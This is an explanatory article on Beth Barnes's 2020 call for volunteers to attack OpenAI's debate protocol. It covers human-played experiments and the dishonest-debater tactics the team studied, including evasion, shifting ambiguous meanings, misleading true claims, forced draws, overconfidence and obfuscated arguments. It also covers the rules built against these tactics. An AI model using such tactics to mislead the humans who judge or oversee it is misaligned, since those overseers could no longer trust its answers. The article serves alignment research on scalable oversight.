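# Beth Barnes's 2020 call for people to break OpenAI's debate protocol

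## What the post asked for and what the experiments were testing

*Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* is a post that Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, published on 19 August 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people want. Her team had been working on debate, a proposed way of training AI in which two systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge's verdict supplies the reward. At that stage, people played the AI systems, following a set of rules that the team called its protocol. Barnes wanted volunteers to play the dishonest debater, who defends the worse answer and may mislead in order to win, and try to beat opponents whom the team had trained to argue honestly.

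The experiments tested the prediction that the person who began with the better answer should win, provided they understood why it was good and had practised the honest side's strategy a bit. A win over somebody who had the right answer but only a vague idea of the reasons would not have counted against the protocol, so a fair test needed well-prepared honest debaters as much as good liars.

### The 2018 proposal

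Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They wanted to address a problem with training AI systems by human approval. A person who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good one and reward the robot for it, but this stops working once the behaviour is too complicated for the person to check. Their solution was to add a second AI system that looks for flaws. Both systems see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, and the systems improve by playing against themselves, as Go programs had already done. After training, the user can take the opening answer without holding a debate.

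Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears most of what bears on the choice, such as the beaches, the season or the merits of Hawaii. The method assumes that a single line of argument between two strong opponents is evidence of how the other lines would have gone. This depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated the claim as an empirical one that might hold in some settings and fail in others. In a plain-language announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018),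 OpenAI conceded that people might be poor judges, either because they are not clever enough or because they believe what they want to believe.

### People in place of AI systems

No AI system of 2018 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, let alone one on matters beyond its human judge. Irving and colleagues instead gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, as a substitute for better reasoning. In their one experiment with software, two debating programs saw a handwritten digit. The judge, a simple image classifier, saw only six pixels of it, chosen in turn by the debaters. One side argued for the true digit, and the other had to commit in advance to a false one. The honest side won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the same classifier got 59.4% right from six random pixels.

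Only the experiments assign a player to lie. In real training, both systems could defend the same answer, and the hope is that they would. But people may tell the truth simply because they prefer to, so to test whether lying is a winning strategy, an experimenter has to make someone lie. If the honest player beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a system that learns to play well should end up honest.

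Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed leaving out the machines and having two experts in some field debate before a layperson. They had tried this informally on a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell also warned that an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might err in the other direction, finding that honesty wins merely because nobody in it had learned to lie well, since most experts have practice only in telling the truth about their subject. Barnes's call for skilled deceivers reads like an answer to that worry.

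*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, February 2020) makes the case for using human experts in place of AI systems with the example of a physicist who is hired to answer physics questions and paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist has a reason to be lazy and wrong. An AI system that knows more physics than any human, and whose reward depends on a human's impression of its answers, is in much the same position. Rules that give the physicist a reason to be honest might therefore work for the AI system too. If nobody can find such rules for human experts, training very capable systems on open-ended tasks will probably be hard as well.

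Finding a volunteer who could reliably win dishonestly would have been more informative than any number of honest wins. Barnes and colleagues admitted that a protocol that withstood every human attack might still fail against debaters with greater than human skill. In April 2021, Barnes likewise told Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that strong assurance was unlikely and that one should hope for principled arguments for why a given rule excludes whole classes of strategy.

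### The terms of the call

Barnes wanted people who knew enough physics to understand the questions, were very good at argument and deception, and believed that some dishonest strategy ought to win. They were to be adversarial during the debates but otherwise cooperate and help work out the rules of the test. They also had to be available during the day, Pacific time. The questions were mostly a few of the harder ones from the early sections of *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems, along with some puzzles and paradoxes from probability and statistics. Judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and had five minutes to judge the final round. That round covered a single claim, because each new round under the protocol takes up one disputed claim from the round before.

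Barnes planned to start with a pilot involving a few adversaries, and expected it to expose holes in the experimental rules that were unrelated to debate itself. If the team could fix those holes and still believed the mechanism was sound, it would probably test it harder, for example by recruiting more people or offering prizes for dishonest wins. The post offered no pay to dishonest debaters, though Barnes asked to hear from anyone who would take part only for pay or prizes. A later edit offered $30 an hour to people willing to become trained honest debaters, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more.

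Barnes linked to a separate document for the detailed rules, the experiment plan and tips for debaters. A search found no public copy of it, so the exact rules a volunteer would have faced in August 2020 are somewhat uncertain. The published versions of the rules closest to that date are from February and December 2020.

### The working loop and the 90% standard

The call for adversaries was one step in a routine the team had settled into by the end of 2019. The team ran debates and checked whether they worked. If they did, it tried harder to break them by holding more debates, choosing harder questions, recruiting attackers from inside and outside the company, or offering a bounty. If they failed, it tried to isolate the problem with a practical example or a theoretical description, designed a rule against it, made the rule practical for human players, and ran more debates. A protocol that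 held up against the hardest questions and the most devious opponents could be used to train AI, while even one question on which a lie reliably won would be a warning that human evaluators may misjudge what a more expert system tells them. In February 2020 the team was still attacking its own rules, because failures were easy to find. Its search for outsiders in August suggests that failures had become harder to find.

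Success meant that judges identified the correct answer more than 90% of the time. At that stage, they had at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. A more subjective requirement was that the experimenters and participants should feel that dishonest answers were at a fundamental disadvantage.

The team had begun with a more conventional format, in which the two sides took turns writing free-text statements of up to 350 characters. They planned to collect many verdicts from Mechanical Turk workers and compare them with two baselines: how often judges were right before reading anything, and how often they were right after reading one explanation, of either the correct or the incorrect answer. Barnes and colleagues moved away from this partly because the workers tended to rush. The team switched to very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour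 on the task, but the debates still did not work reliably.

The team also used a fixed threshold, rather than a comparison with a baseline, because debate needs honesty to have a systematic advantage, and a statistically significant improvement can fall well short of that. If debate raised judges' accuracy from 50% to 65%, it would beat the baseline, but a liar would still win about one debate in three, which is enough wins for a model to learn from in training. Testing against a fixed threshold was also quicker, so the team could change a rule and try again sooner.

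A 90% threshold alone doesn't measure how much of the judges' success comes from the debate, because a judge who knows the physics will exceed it without reading the debate. The selection of judges and questions had to make up for the missing baseline.

### Judges and questions

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, December 2020) describes how the team screened judges. Early recruits had given poor verdicts, at least partly through inattention or weak critical reasoning. The team therefore wrote a short test and accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one problem wrong in a physics quiz. The quiz was significantly easier than the debate questions, so the second condition excluded people who were likely to see the answer unaided. Barnes and Christiano wrote that these recruits came from Positly, an online recruitment service, but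 Barnes named Mechanical Turk in the August post and again in 2021. None of these accounts explains the difference.

Judges were told to assume that at least one debater was perfectly honest, so a single proven lie was enough to settle a debate. Nobody overseeing a real AI system could count on that assumption. Barnes and colleagues argued that it is harmless in theory, because if honesty beats every dishonest strategy under the assumption, honesty is still the best strategy. They were less sure about training, where both systems might start out dishonest and the judge would have no reliable way to reward the one that lied less.

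As for the questions, smart and attentive judges had to get them wrong frequently while debaters could reliably get them right. The experimenters had to be able to follow the problem, which was to have one clearly right answer, little formal mathematics and no simple argument that would end the matter at once. One of the team's examples concerns an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water: when it melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same? (It stays the same, since floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the bubble weighs next to nothing.)

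The debaters also had to be confident because they understood the answer, and a question about slinkies, the coiled-spring toys, failed this requirement. Videos show definitively how the slinky behaves, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a compelling explanation of why. The team did not expect debate to work for someone who can only point to the evidence, and decided to avoid such questions. Several other promising questions failed because the team discovered, while building the dishonest case, that the wording made that case fairly reasonable. Later the team added a "question-definer", who knew no more physics than a judge, did not see the debate, and answered queries about what the problem meant.

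Barnes and colleagues selected questions this way to find faults in the debate protocol. They wanted "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't", so a success rate on these questions, high or low, would be little evidence of how debate performs on questions in general.

### The missing results

No win rates are on record for honest or dishonest debaters. Barnes and Christiano gave none in December 2020, and did not say how many people had answered the August call. The comments under the post give no figures either. One reader called it one of their favourite job requirements ever, and another liked the sound of it but probably had no time.

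Barnes and Christiano thanked Mark Xu, Chris Painter, Mihnea Maftei and Ronny Fernandez for taking part in many debates, and four contractors for their part in the experiments. They didn't say how any of them had joined, so these people cannot be assumed to have responded to the post. The team had already thanked Painter as a contractor in February, six months before the post.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work, which was more like fiddling around. She said people pretended to be the models and played to win, and the team changed the rules when the wrong side did too well. The surviving evidence is similarly informal. It consists of dishonest tactics, the rules the team wrote against them, and one tactic, the obfuscated argument, for which the team found no rule.

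## The dishonest tactics that the rules were built to stop

By August 2020 the rules had become "somewhat complicated", as Barnes put it. Most of them existed because a dishonest debater had found a way to win, or at least avoid losing, under simpler rules. Barnes and colleagues had published a full rule set in February 2020, and Barnes and Christiano attached a list of problems and solutions to their December update.

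### Evasion

In the early free-text debates, a dishonest debater could often avoid answering a question by ignoring it, calling it too vague, or replying with another question, and the judge lost track of which objections had been addressed. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly and varied in density. The opponent pretended not to understand, asked for clarification to gain time, and added a new question about another part of the problem. In debates like this, both debaters tended to end up repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases.

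Dishonest debaters also did well when they got to choose how to approach the problem. They would break it down wrongly, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. The honest side seemed to do worse when it spent the debate attacking such a case than when it made its own.

Having able judges spend about an hour on a debate did not solve this problem, and Barnes told Filan that it was more fundamental than reading comprehension. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson can read every word closely and still not know which alleged mistake to look into, though the physicists do. The team therefore wanted rules that would make the debaters use their knowledge to direct the judge to the flaw. It chose recursion, in which one disputed claim becomes the whole subject of the next round, so that the dispute narrows until a judge can settle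 it.

Barnes and colleagues illustrated the February rules with a debate about how many prime numbers there are up to 20. There are eight, and the dishonest debater says nine. Each player first states a position and supports it with two to four claims, using at most 250 characters in total. They write at the same time, so neither has the advantage of the first or last word, and both have to build a case as well as attack one. Each then has another 250 characters to object to single claims in the other's argument or to the way the claims fit together.

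A debater who receives an objection either concedes it, making it part of their argument, or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The team had not decided how to choose among several, so for the time being it let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder for the honest one. In the example, the dispute moves from the number of primes up to 20 to the number up to 10 (four or five), and then to the number between 5 and 10 (one or two). The debate ends when it reaches a preset depth or when no challenged objection is left. The judge may read the earlier rounds for context but decides only who won the last one, and that debater wins the whole debate.

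Under these rules a liar can no longer change the subject, and a claim that looks false on close inspection is risky to make. But judges were also supposed to assume that a conceded objection would probably have proved valid, and Barnes and colleagues were "pretty sure" that this was wrong. If an honest debater has an 80% chance of defeating an objection but an 85% chance of winning the debate after conceding it, they should concede, even though the objection is probably bad.

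The February rules also made the result depend only on the last round, regardless of what a player had said earlier. The team was changing this by July 2020. When abramdemski (2020), in *How should AI debate be judged?*, asked how judges were supposed to decide, Christiano replied that under the newer, unpublished rules the players returned to the original debate after settling the narrower dispute and could then make new arguments. An untenable claim would eventually count against the debater who made it. It is unclear how much of this survived, because judges still rule on the final round in the August post, and that round still decides the winner in the December summary. Christiano added that, in practice, the team told judges to assume that both answers were reasonable. The player whose arguments were simple enough to prove in the remaining rounds usually won.

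### Ambiguity

Recursion gave dishonest debaters a new way to exploit ambiguity. A round about one small claim leaves out most of the context that gave the claim its meaning, and 250 characters are too few to restore it. A debater could make an ambiguous claim, use it to support the wrong answer, and decide later what it had meant. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim and, when challenged, retreats to a modest one that sounds the same.

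The team's main example came from a debate about an iceberg that floats in a tub of water and has a large air bubble inside it. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. In this argument, "the iceberg" could mean the whole object, including the air, or only the ice.

Suppose the iceberg weighs 9 kilograms, so it displaces 9 litres of water when it floats. At first, 8 litres of ice and 1 litre of trapped air lie below the waterline. When the air escapes, water fills the hole and the ice settles until 9 litres of it are submerged. That is 1 litre more ice under water than before, but the total displacement is still 9 litres, so nothing spills.

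The dishonest argument has two steps, that the displacement increases and that the water therefore spills. If the honest debater attacks the first step, the liar says they meant the ice, whose submerged volume does increase. If the honest debater attacks the second, the liar says they meant the whole object, which would make the water spill if it displaced more. Both defences are sound, and a judge who sees only one of them has no reason to object. The honest debater could try to explain that the liar had changed the meaning of "displacement" between rounds, but this used up scarce characters, was hard to follow and did not work reliably. Judges could not simply penalise ambiguity either, because the honest debater's statements were inevitably ambiguous too.

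The February response was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved at an earlier point. The copy does not know what happened later in the debate. Instead of making an argument, a debater could choose any earlier claim, objection or answer and write a question about it of up to 200 characters. A copy of whoever had written the chosen statement, saved just after they wrote it, replied within the same limit. The debater could ask the question perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This happened outside the main debate, so it took none of the judge's time until somebody quoted it.

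In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks a copy of the other debater whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air below the waterline, or only the ice. The copy cannot tell which answer will be convenient later.

- If it usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice under water does not mean more displacement in total.
- If it usually answers "ice and air", the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air does not sink but escapes.
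- If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge two that contradict each other.
- If it refuses to choose, the honest debater rephrases the question and then quotes the refusal. A player who would not say whether a claim was true should not be able to rely on it afterwards.

The primes example uses a similar trick. To claim there are five primes up to 10, the dishonest debater counts three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", counting 5 in both groups. Under cross-examination, they have to say whether "between" includes 5. If it does, the groups overlap and the sum is wrong, and if it doesn't, the second group contains only 7.

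Barnes gave others most of the credit for this idea. She told Filan that she had wanted debaters to commit in advance to every claim they might need, but nobody could write a reply to every possible attack. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking a version of the debater without the later knowledge what a statement meant. The statement then means whatever the debater would have said it meant right after writing it.

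### Cross-examination without copies

The method requires a saved copy of a debater, which is impossible with a human. It also assumes that the honest debater can predict the liar's answers and so choose the right step to attack. This is plausible for two copies of one AI model, particularly if they share their internal computations, as Barnes envisaged, but much less so for two people. The team proposed two substitutes.

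Under backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer in cross-examination can take the debate back to the round the question was about. The opponent settles on an answer, and the two replay the debate from there, both knowing the answer. A debate that ends without backtracking is equivalent to one in which both sides had committed to their answers beforehand. But a losing player could backtrack forever, so the method works only if debaters act in good faith. Barnes and colleagues thought this acceptable where the only problem was making the game playable for humans. In December, Barnes and Christiano also told debaters to discuss their intended answers as fully as possible in advance.

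The other substitute was a debate between teams of two. In the February version, one member of each team left the room while the other two debated and wrote notes on what they meant, which the judge did not see. A debater who suspected an opponent of adapting an answer to suit the moment could challenge it. The opponent's partner then read the debate only up to the challenged statement and answered independently. The challenger's partner read the whole debate and both answers, and guessed which answer had come from the absent teammate. A correct guess won the debate outright.

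A reader commenting on the February post found a serious flaw in this. A blind guess is right half the time, so even if a wrong guess lost the debate, a team that expected less than a 50% chance with the judge would do better to issue a challenge, whether or not it suspected anything. A liar who was certain to lose could get a 50% chance of winning, which would be fatal to a protocol meant to favour honesty more than 90% of the time. A second commenter agreed and suggested asking both opponents a yes-or-no question and giving the challenger the win if their answers differed, but saw that two honest teammates might also answer a sufficiently obscure question differently. It also emerged in the discussion that a pair could avoid ever disagreeing by always saying yes.

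In the December 2020 version, the absent teammate sees the debate only up to the original statement and then answers the cross-examination questions. This removes the guess and the coin flip, and gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes for their partners.

Barnes and colleagues also had a worry that applied more to AI debaters than to people. Under cross-examination, a dishonest debater needs to be consistent with its own earlier copy but unpredictable to its opponent, even though all three are copies of the same model. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates cannot coordinate privately and lose if they choose different moves. Any habit that helps teammates match also lets the other team predict and beat them, but if they choose at random, they fail to match. The researchers thought this game had no equilibrium,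 meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep, so training on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

### True claims with a misleading implication

A dishonest debater can also avoid saying anything false. In the primes example, the debater could state openly that there are three primes from 0 to 5 and two from 5 to 10, counting the endpoints in both cases. Both claims are true, and the error lies in adding them together, so the honest debater loses if they have to choose one claim for the next round.

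The February rules dealt with true but misleading claims by allowing debaters to object to the structure of an argument. By December, the team had added a question to each argument about which answer was better, given everything the two sides had said in that round. An honest debater could recurse on that question and explain why a list of true claims did not support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano called this a meta-debate.

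The February debates were about whether adding an objection made a claim more accurate and helpful. In December, both sides answered a question and the judge chose the better answer. The format changed because it can be difficult to decide whether a claim is simply "true". For example, it is unclear whether "the king of France is bald" is false or fails in some other way, since France has no king. A cautious answer could now beat an unjustifiably confident one.

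But "better" is a broad word. Barnes told Filan about a team in American competitive debating that argued the judges should favour its answer because this would make debating more fun, and so benefit students. A debater in the protocol might likewise argue that choosing their answer would do some good in the world. Barnes doubted that a rule should forbid such appeals, since people also want to ask AI systems what they ought to do.

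### Stalling

Barnes said that the team worried about dishonest debaters forcing draws just as much as about them winning, because a method that usually ends in a draw is useless for training. If the player who chose the next topic were picked at random, a dishonest debater could ask the same question every time they were picked, and the debate might never reach a claim that the judge could understand. In February, Barnes and colleagues had listed forced draws as an open concern and suspected that cross-examination might create new ways to force them.

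The December rules added a recursion payment, a small part of the score that a debater gives up to choose which claim the next round is about. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to make the payment. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater makes the payment and chooses the claim. If both are, one of them is selected at random to do so.

Suppose winning the final round is worth 10 points and each payment is 1 point (these numbers are invented). An honest debater who knows of a mistake three rounds down pays 3 points to reach it, wins 10 and finishes with 7. A dishonest debater who pays for three rounds of digging into a sound argument finds no mistake and finishes on minus 3, while the honest opponent, who has paid nothing, has zero. Without payments, the same tactic would have left them level. If the dishonest debater won't pay, the honest one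 can steer the debate to the mistake, or let it end where the honest answer already looks better.

The size of the point deduction matters because, with these numbers, an honest debater would lose points overall by pursuing a mistake eleven rounds down. The debater also has to know which branch contains the mistake, since guessing could mean losing points repeatedly without finding it.

### Overconfidence

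A contest with one winner per claim works badly when the honest answer is a probability. Barnes and Christiano gave the example of a claim with a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. The higher figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. An AI system trained to win as often as possible would learn to exaggerate.

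They therefore proposed to train debaters on their expected score under a proper scoring rule, which gives players the best average score when they state the probability they actually believe. They chose a rule based on KL distance, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The score is the logarithm of the probability that a debater gave to what turned out to be true. With natural logarithms, the two answers score as follows.

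| Stated probability | Score if the claim is true | Score if it is false | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | −0.020 | −3.912 | −0.098 |
| 99.99% | −0.0001 | −9.210 | −0.184 |

The expected score for the honest answer is 0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02, or about −0.098. For the exaggerated answer it is 0.98 × ln 0.9999 + 0.02 × ln 0.0001, or about −0.184. Exaggerating gains about 0.02 points 98% of the time and loses about 5.3 points the other 2%, so it lowers the score on average. This assumes that the judge's verdicts match the truth. If they don't, debaters learn to predict the verdicts instead of the truth.

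Probabilities also let dishonest debaters exploit the links between claims. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that if A and B are both true, the honest answer must be wrong. The honest debater is sure that A and B cannot both be true but does not know which is false. Giving each a 50% chance does not express this, and anyone who treated the two claims as independent would conclude that there was a 25% chance that both were true. Under the December rules, when one player asks a series of questions, both players answer each one on the assumption that the questioner's earlier answers are correct. The honest debater can then say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that B has no chance of being true if A is.

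### How far the team tested the fixes

No win rates are on record, so the team's impressions are the only guide to how well these rules worked. Barnes and colleagues wrote in February that cross-examination seemed to help in practice and looked promising in several examples, but they had not yet tried the teams of two. Barnes and Christiano based their case for recursion payments and scoring rules on the incentives these create.

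Barnes told Filan in April 2021 that ambiguity and the failure to focus on the right point were among the problems "we think we just fixed". In February 2020 the team had been less sure about cross-examination, thinking that some dishonest strategy might still defeat it, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency.

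## Obfuscated arguments, the tactic that the rules did not stop

The rules described so far depend on the honest debater knowing where the opponent's mistake is. Recursion lets the honest debater lead the judge to the mistake, and cross-examination keeps the opponent from changing what the mistaken claim meant. Neither helps if the honest debater knows there is a mistake but can't find it. The team had already run into this problem by February 2020.

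### The water-pipe debate

In a debate that Barnes and colleagues described that month, Barnes argued both sides of whether one pipe squirts water further than another. She was confident that without friction both jets had to reach equally far, since otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine, so any real difference would have to come from friction or some other loss of energy. For the dishonest side she used the Bernoulli principle, which holds that a fluid's pressure is lower where it flows faster, provided no energy is lost. This seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt further. As the honest debater, Barnes was pretty sure the argument was wrong, but she could not point to the flaw.

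A judge might have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler. But that would have meant weighing two large arguments against each other, which the team doubted would work in fields the judge did not understand. The verdict was supposed to depend on one very small claim, and the rules treated an argument as correct if the opposing debater could not show a flaw in it.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a wrong answer that both debaters know is flawed but in which neither can find the flaw. In February the team called this the long computation problem and worried that it would let a liar force a draw. By December, Barnes and Christiano were calling it the obfuscated arguments problem, had made it the main finding of their update, and said they had no fix. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that the best play in a debate might need more computation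 than the debaters had. The new observation was that people debating in ordinary language could often create such situations on purpose, and that the result looked much like an honest argument.

### How to build one

A debater defending an answer picks a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it has to be substantial enough that, if it is false, assuming it helps to prove the answer. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends each of those claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to make a false conclusion easy to defend.

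Barnes and Christiano worked out an exact version of the tactic in formal logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose a liar has to defend F, which is false. The liar picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true and argues for F with two claims, A and "A implies F". If A is true, the implication is false, and if A is false, the implication counts as true. So exactly one of the two claims is wrong, but a debater who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which.

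The liar then picks B and C, each also about 50% likely. To defend A, the liar claims that B implies A, and that "B implies A" implies A. To defend "A implies F", the liar does the same with C. Exactly one of these four new claims is false.

| What is in fact true | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | B implies A |
| A is false, B is false | "B implies A" implies A |
| A is true, C is true | C implies "A implies F" |
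| A is true, C is false | "C implies 'A implies F'" implies "A implies F" |

The claims about B are roundabout because that form keeps the number of mistakes at one. If the liar had defended A with "B" and "B implies A", B might have been false even when A was true, which would have given the honest debater a second mistake to find. In the roundabout form, a true claim always splits into two true claims, and a false claim always splits into one true claim and one false one.

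Ten splits produce 1,024 final claims, one of them false. A debater who knew where it was could reach it in ten choices, as recursion was meant to allow. A debater who has to guess reaches it once in 1,024 tries on average, and recursion payments penalize each failed search. The honest debater can truthfully say only that any given final claim has a 99.9% chance of being true. The judge then sees an almost certainly correct claim that one debater vouches for and the other slightly doubts.

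Barnes and colleagues had described something similar with numbers. Suppose both debaters can count the items in a small interval but can only estimate the count for a large one. A liar who overstates the total by eight can spread the excess evenly over the two halves, then over the quarters, and so on. When the debate reaches an interval small enough to count, the liar's figure for it is probably right.

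### Why the honest complaint sounds the same

RSA-2048 is a very large number known to be the product of two primes that are extremely hard to find. Barnes and Christiano imagined a debate about whether it has any prime factors (other than itself). The honest debater runs a primality test, a quick calculation that shows whether a number is prime without finding its factors, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The proof has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never classifies a prime as composite.

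The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it, choosing X so that the two claims seem equally likely to be wrong. The honest debater can only reply that one of them must be false. Anyone who could reliably identify the false claim could soon factor RSA-2048 by repeatedly halving the range.

But the dishonest debater can make the same complaint about the honest proof, claiming there is a mistake in the lemma or the inference without saying which. However far the two sides expand their arguments, one will say that a step is correct and the other that it has a small chance of being wrong. Since the honest proof has no wrong steps and the dishonest argument has very few, the judge can tell them apart only by checking a great many steps, and a judge with enough time for that would not need a debate.

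Barnes and Christiano did not think that this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that a mistake in a primality proof is far easier to find than the factors of a huge number. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be evidence for the proof, even though failing to name a factor would not be evidence that the number is prime. Barnes also told Filan that the real proof would not be very long.

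The physics cases were less obvious. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each example was a tree of questions, and each question had an honest and a dishonest answer. At the early branches it was unclear which half of the tree contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it other than reading every node.

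They also looked for signs that would identify such arguments. A liar's argument does not follow the reasoning that led the liar to a belief, but an honest expert who relied on intuition may also have to build a quite different argument for a layperson. Obfuscated arguments are long and fail if any one of many steps fails, but the same is true of many honest ones. The two honest argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew for comparison had about 30 nodes each, with less than half of the tree filled in. A judge would often have needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side at the ends of the branches, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

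### How strong the evidence is

In April 2021, Barnes told Filan that "we haven't robustly experimentally shown that you can in fact do this". The team had made up a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and concluded that a person would get good at it with practice. She felt pessimistic but did not think others had to accept the result. A reader of the December update had asked whether the team had tested if other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes replied that it had not done so systematically. The physics trees therefore show that their own makers could not see an easy way to find the mistake, but a fresh expert might have done better.

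Barnes has since become less sure that the recipe always works. In 2024 she commented that an obfuscated argument has to spread the chance of error over many claims, which is easy with prime factors but may often be hard. In 2025 she thought it plausible that the recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest players in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, since they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

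### What the problem does to the theory

The original case for debate rested partly on computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them or to check an answer. A "polynomial" amount of time or memory grows like a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, and is considered manageable. An "exponential" amount can double with every added symbol. The case for debate used three classes of yes-or-no problems.

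- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP contains the problems where every "yes" has a proof that a computer could check in exponential time. The proof itself may be exponentially long.
- MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, contains the problems where a powerful but untrusted prover can write out a proof of polynomial length for every "yes", and a checker with polynomial time and a supply of random numbers will almost always judge it correctly.

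Irving and colleagues had shown in 2018 that debate between ideal players would let a judge limited to polynomial time correctly answer any problem in PSPACE. Cross-examination extended this to NEXP. A judge could seemingly rely on an argument far too long for anyone to read, if a person could understand each step.

Both results assume that the debaters have unlimited computation and can therefore find any flaw. Nobody expected this of real systems, but the team hoped that trained models could represent a huge argument compactly and unpack just the part the judge needed to see. Barnes and Christiano came to think this was too optimistic. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, which are roughly those for which a debater could have written out the whole proof.

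This matters outside complexity theory because experts know many things that they can't prove to a layperson in a reasonable time. Barnes gave Filan the example of a model that trusts a rule of thumb because it worked throughout training. In a debate, the model would have to give a figure for how well the rule worked on each half of the training data and let its opponent challenge either figure. Neither debater would remember the data well enough to know which figure was wrong. Barnes concluded that debate was significantly less powerful than the team had hoped and needed another method alongside it.

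### Two ways round it

One reader of the December update suggested that the honest debater should start a debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that an expert's suspicion often comes from having solved many similar problems and feeling that one approach is messier than another, which is hard to defend claim by claim. She told Filan that she might notice an argument in mechanics looked "a bit fishy", but would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like in quantum physics, and a lay judge is in that position nearly all the time.

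Another reader proposed that both debaters first write out their full arguments, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's text. Barnes replied that this works and is close to how she imagined people would run debates in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down, so it reaches only the complexity class MA, not PSPACE.

The June 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives an overview of doubly-efficient debate, a formal protocol from an earlier paper that also relies on a fully written-out argument. One system writes out every step, including its predictions of what a human would say where the task calls for human judgement. The other system points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest system needs little more computation than solving the problem in human-checkable steps would take. There may be too many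 such steps, however, if the model solves the problem with a shortcut learnt from a vast amount of data. Breaking the shortcut down recursively takes less work but makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

The post also describes a way to test whether a debater can answer the kind of question it claims to answer. In the factoring case, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and gives the product to a fresh copy of the opponent. If the copy claims that an interval contains no factor when it does, the challenger, which knows the primes, can expose the lie. The test requires the challenger to produce a problem together with its solution, and the opponent must be unable to distinguish that problem from the original. For some problems built on cryptographic hash functions, this is computationally infeasible.

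### Prover-estimator debate

The most developed response to obfuscated arguments changes who has to find the mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) sets out a protocol in which one AI system, the prover, Alice, breaks a problem into pieces, and a second, the estimator, Bob, assigns probabilities to them.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability also comes out yes or no, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches Alice's answer.
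2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. Together these imply a new probability for the current claim. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction Alice named, Alice gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, Alice loses.
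4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the players repeat the last two steps.
5. In the final round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimate.

The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late still comes out ahead. If Bob begins with a false estimate, he must either contradict it later by telling the truth or have the human judge it at the end.

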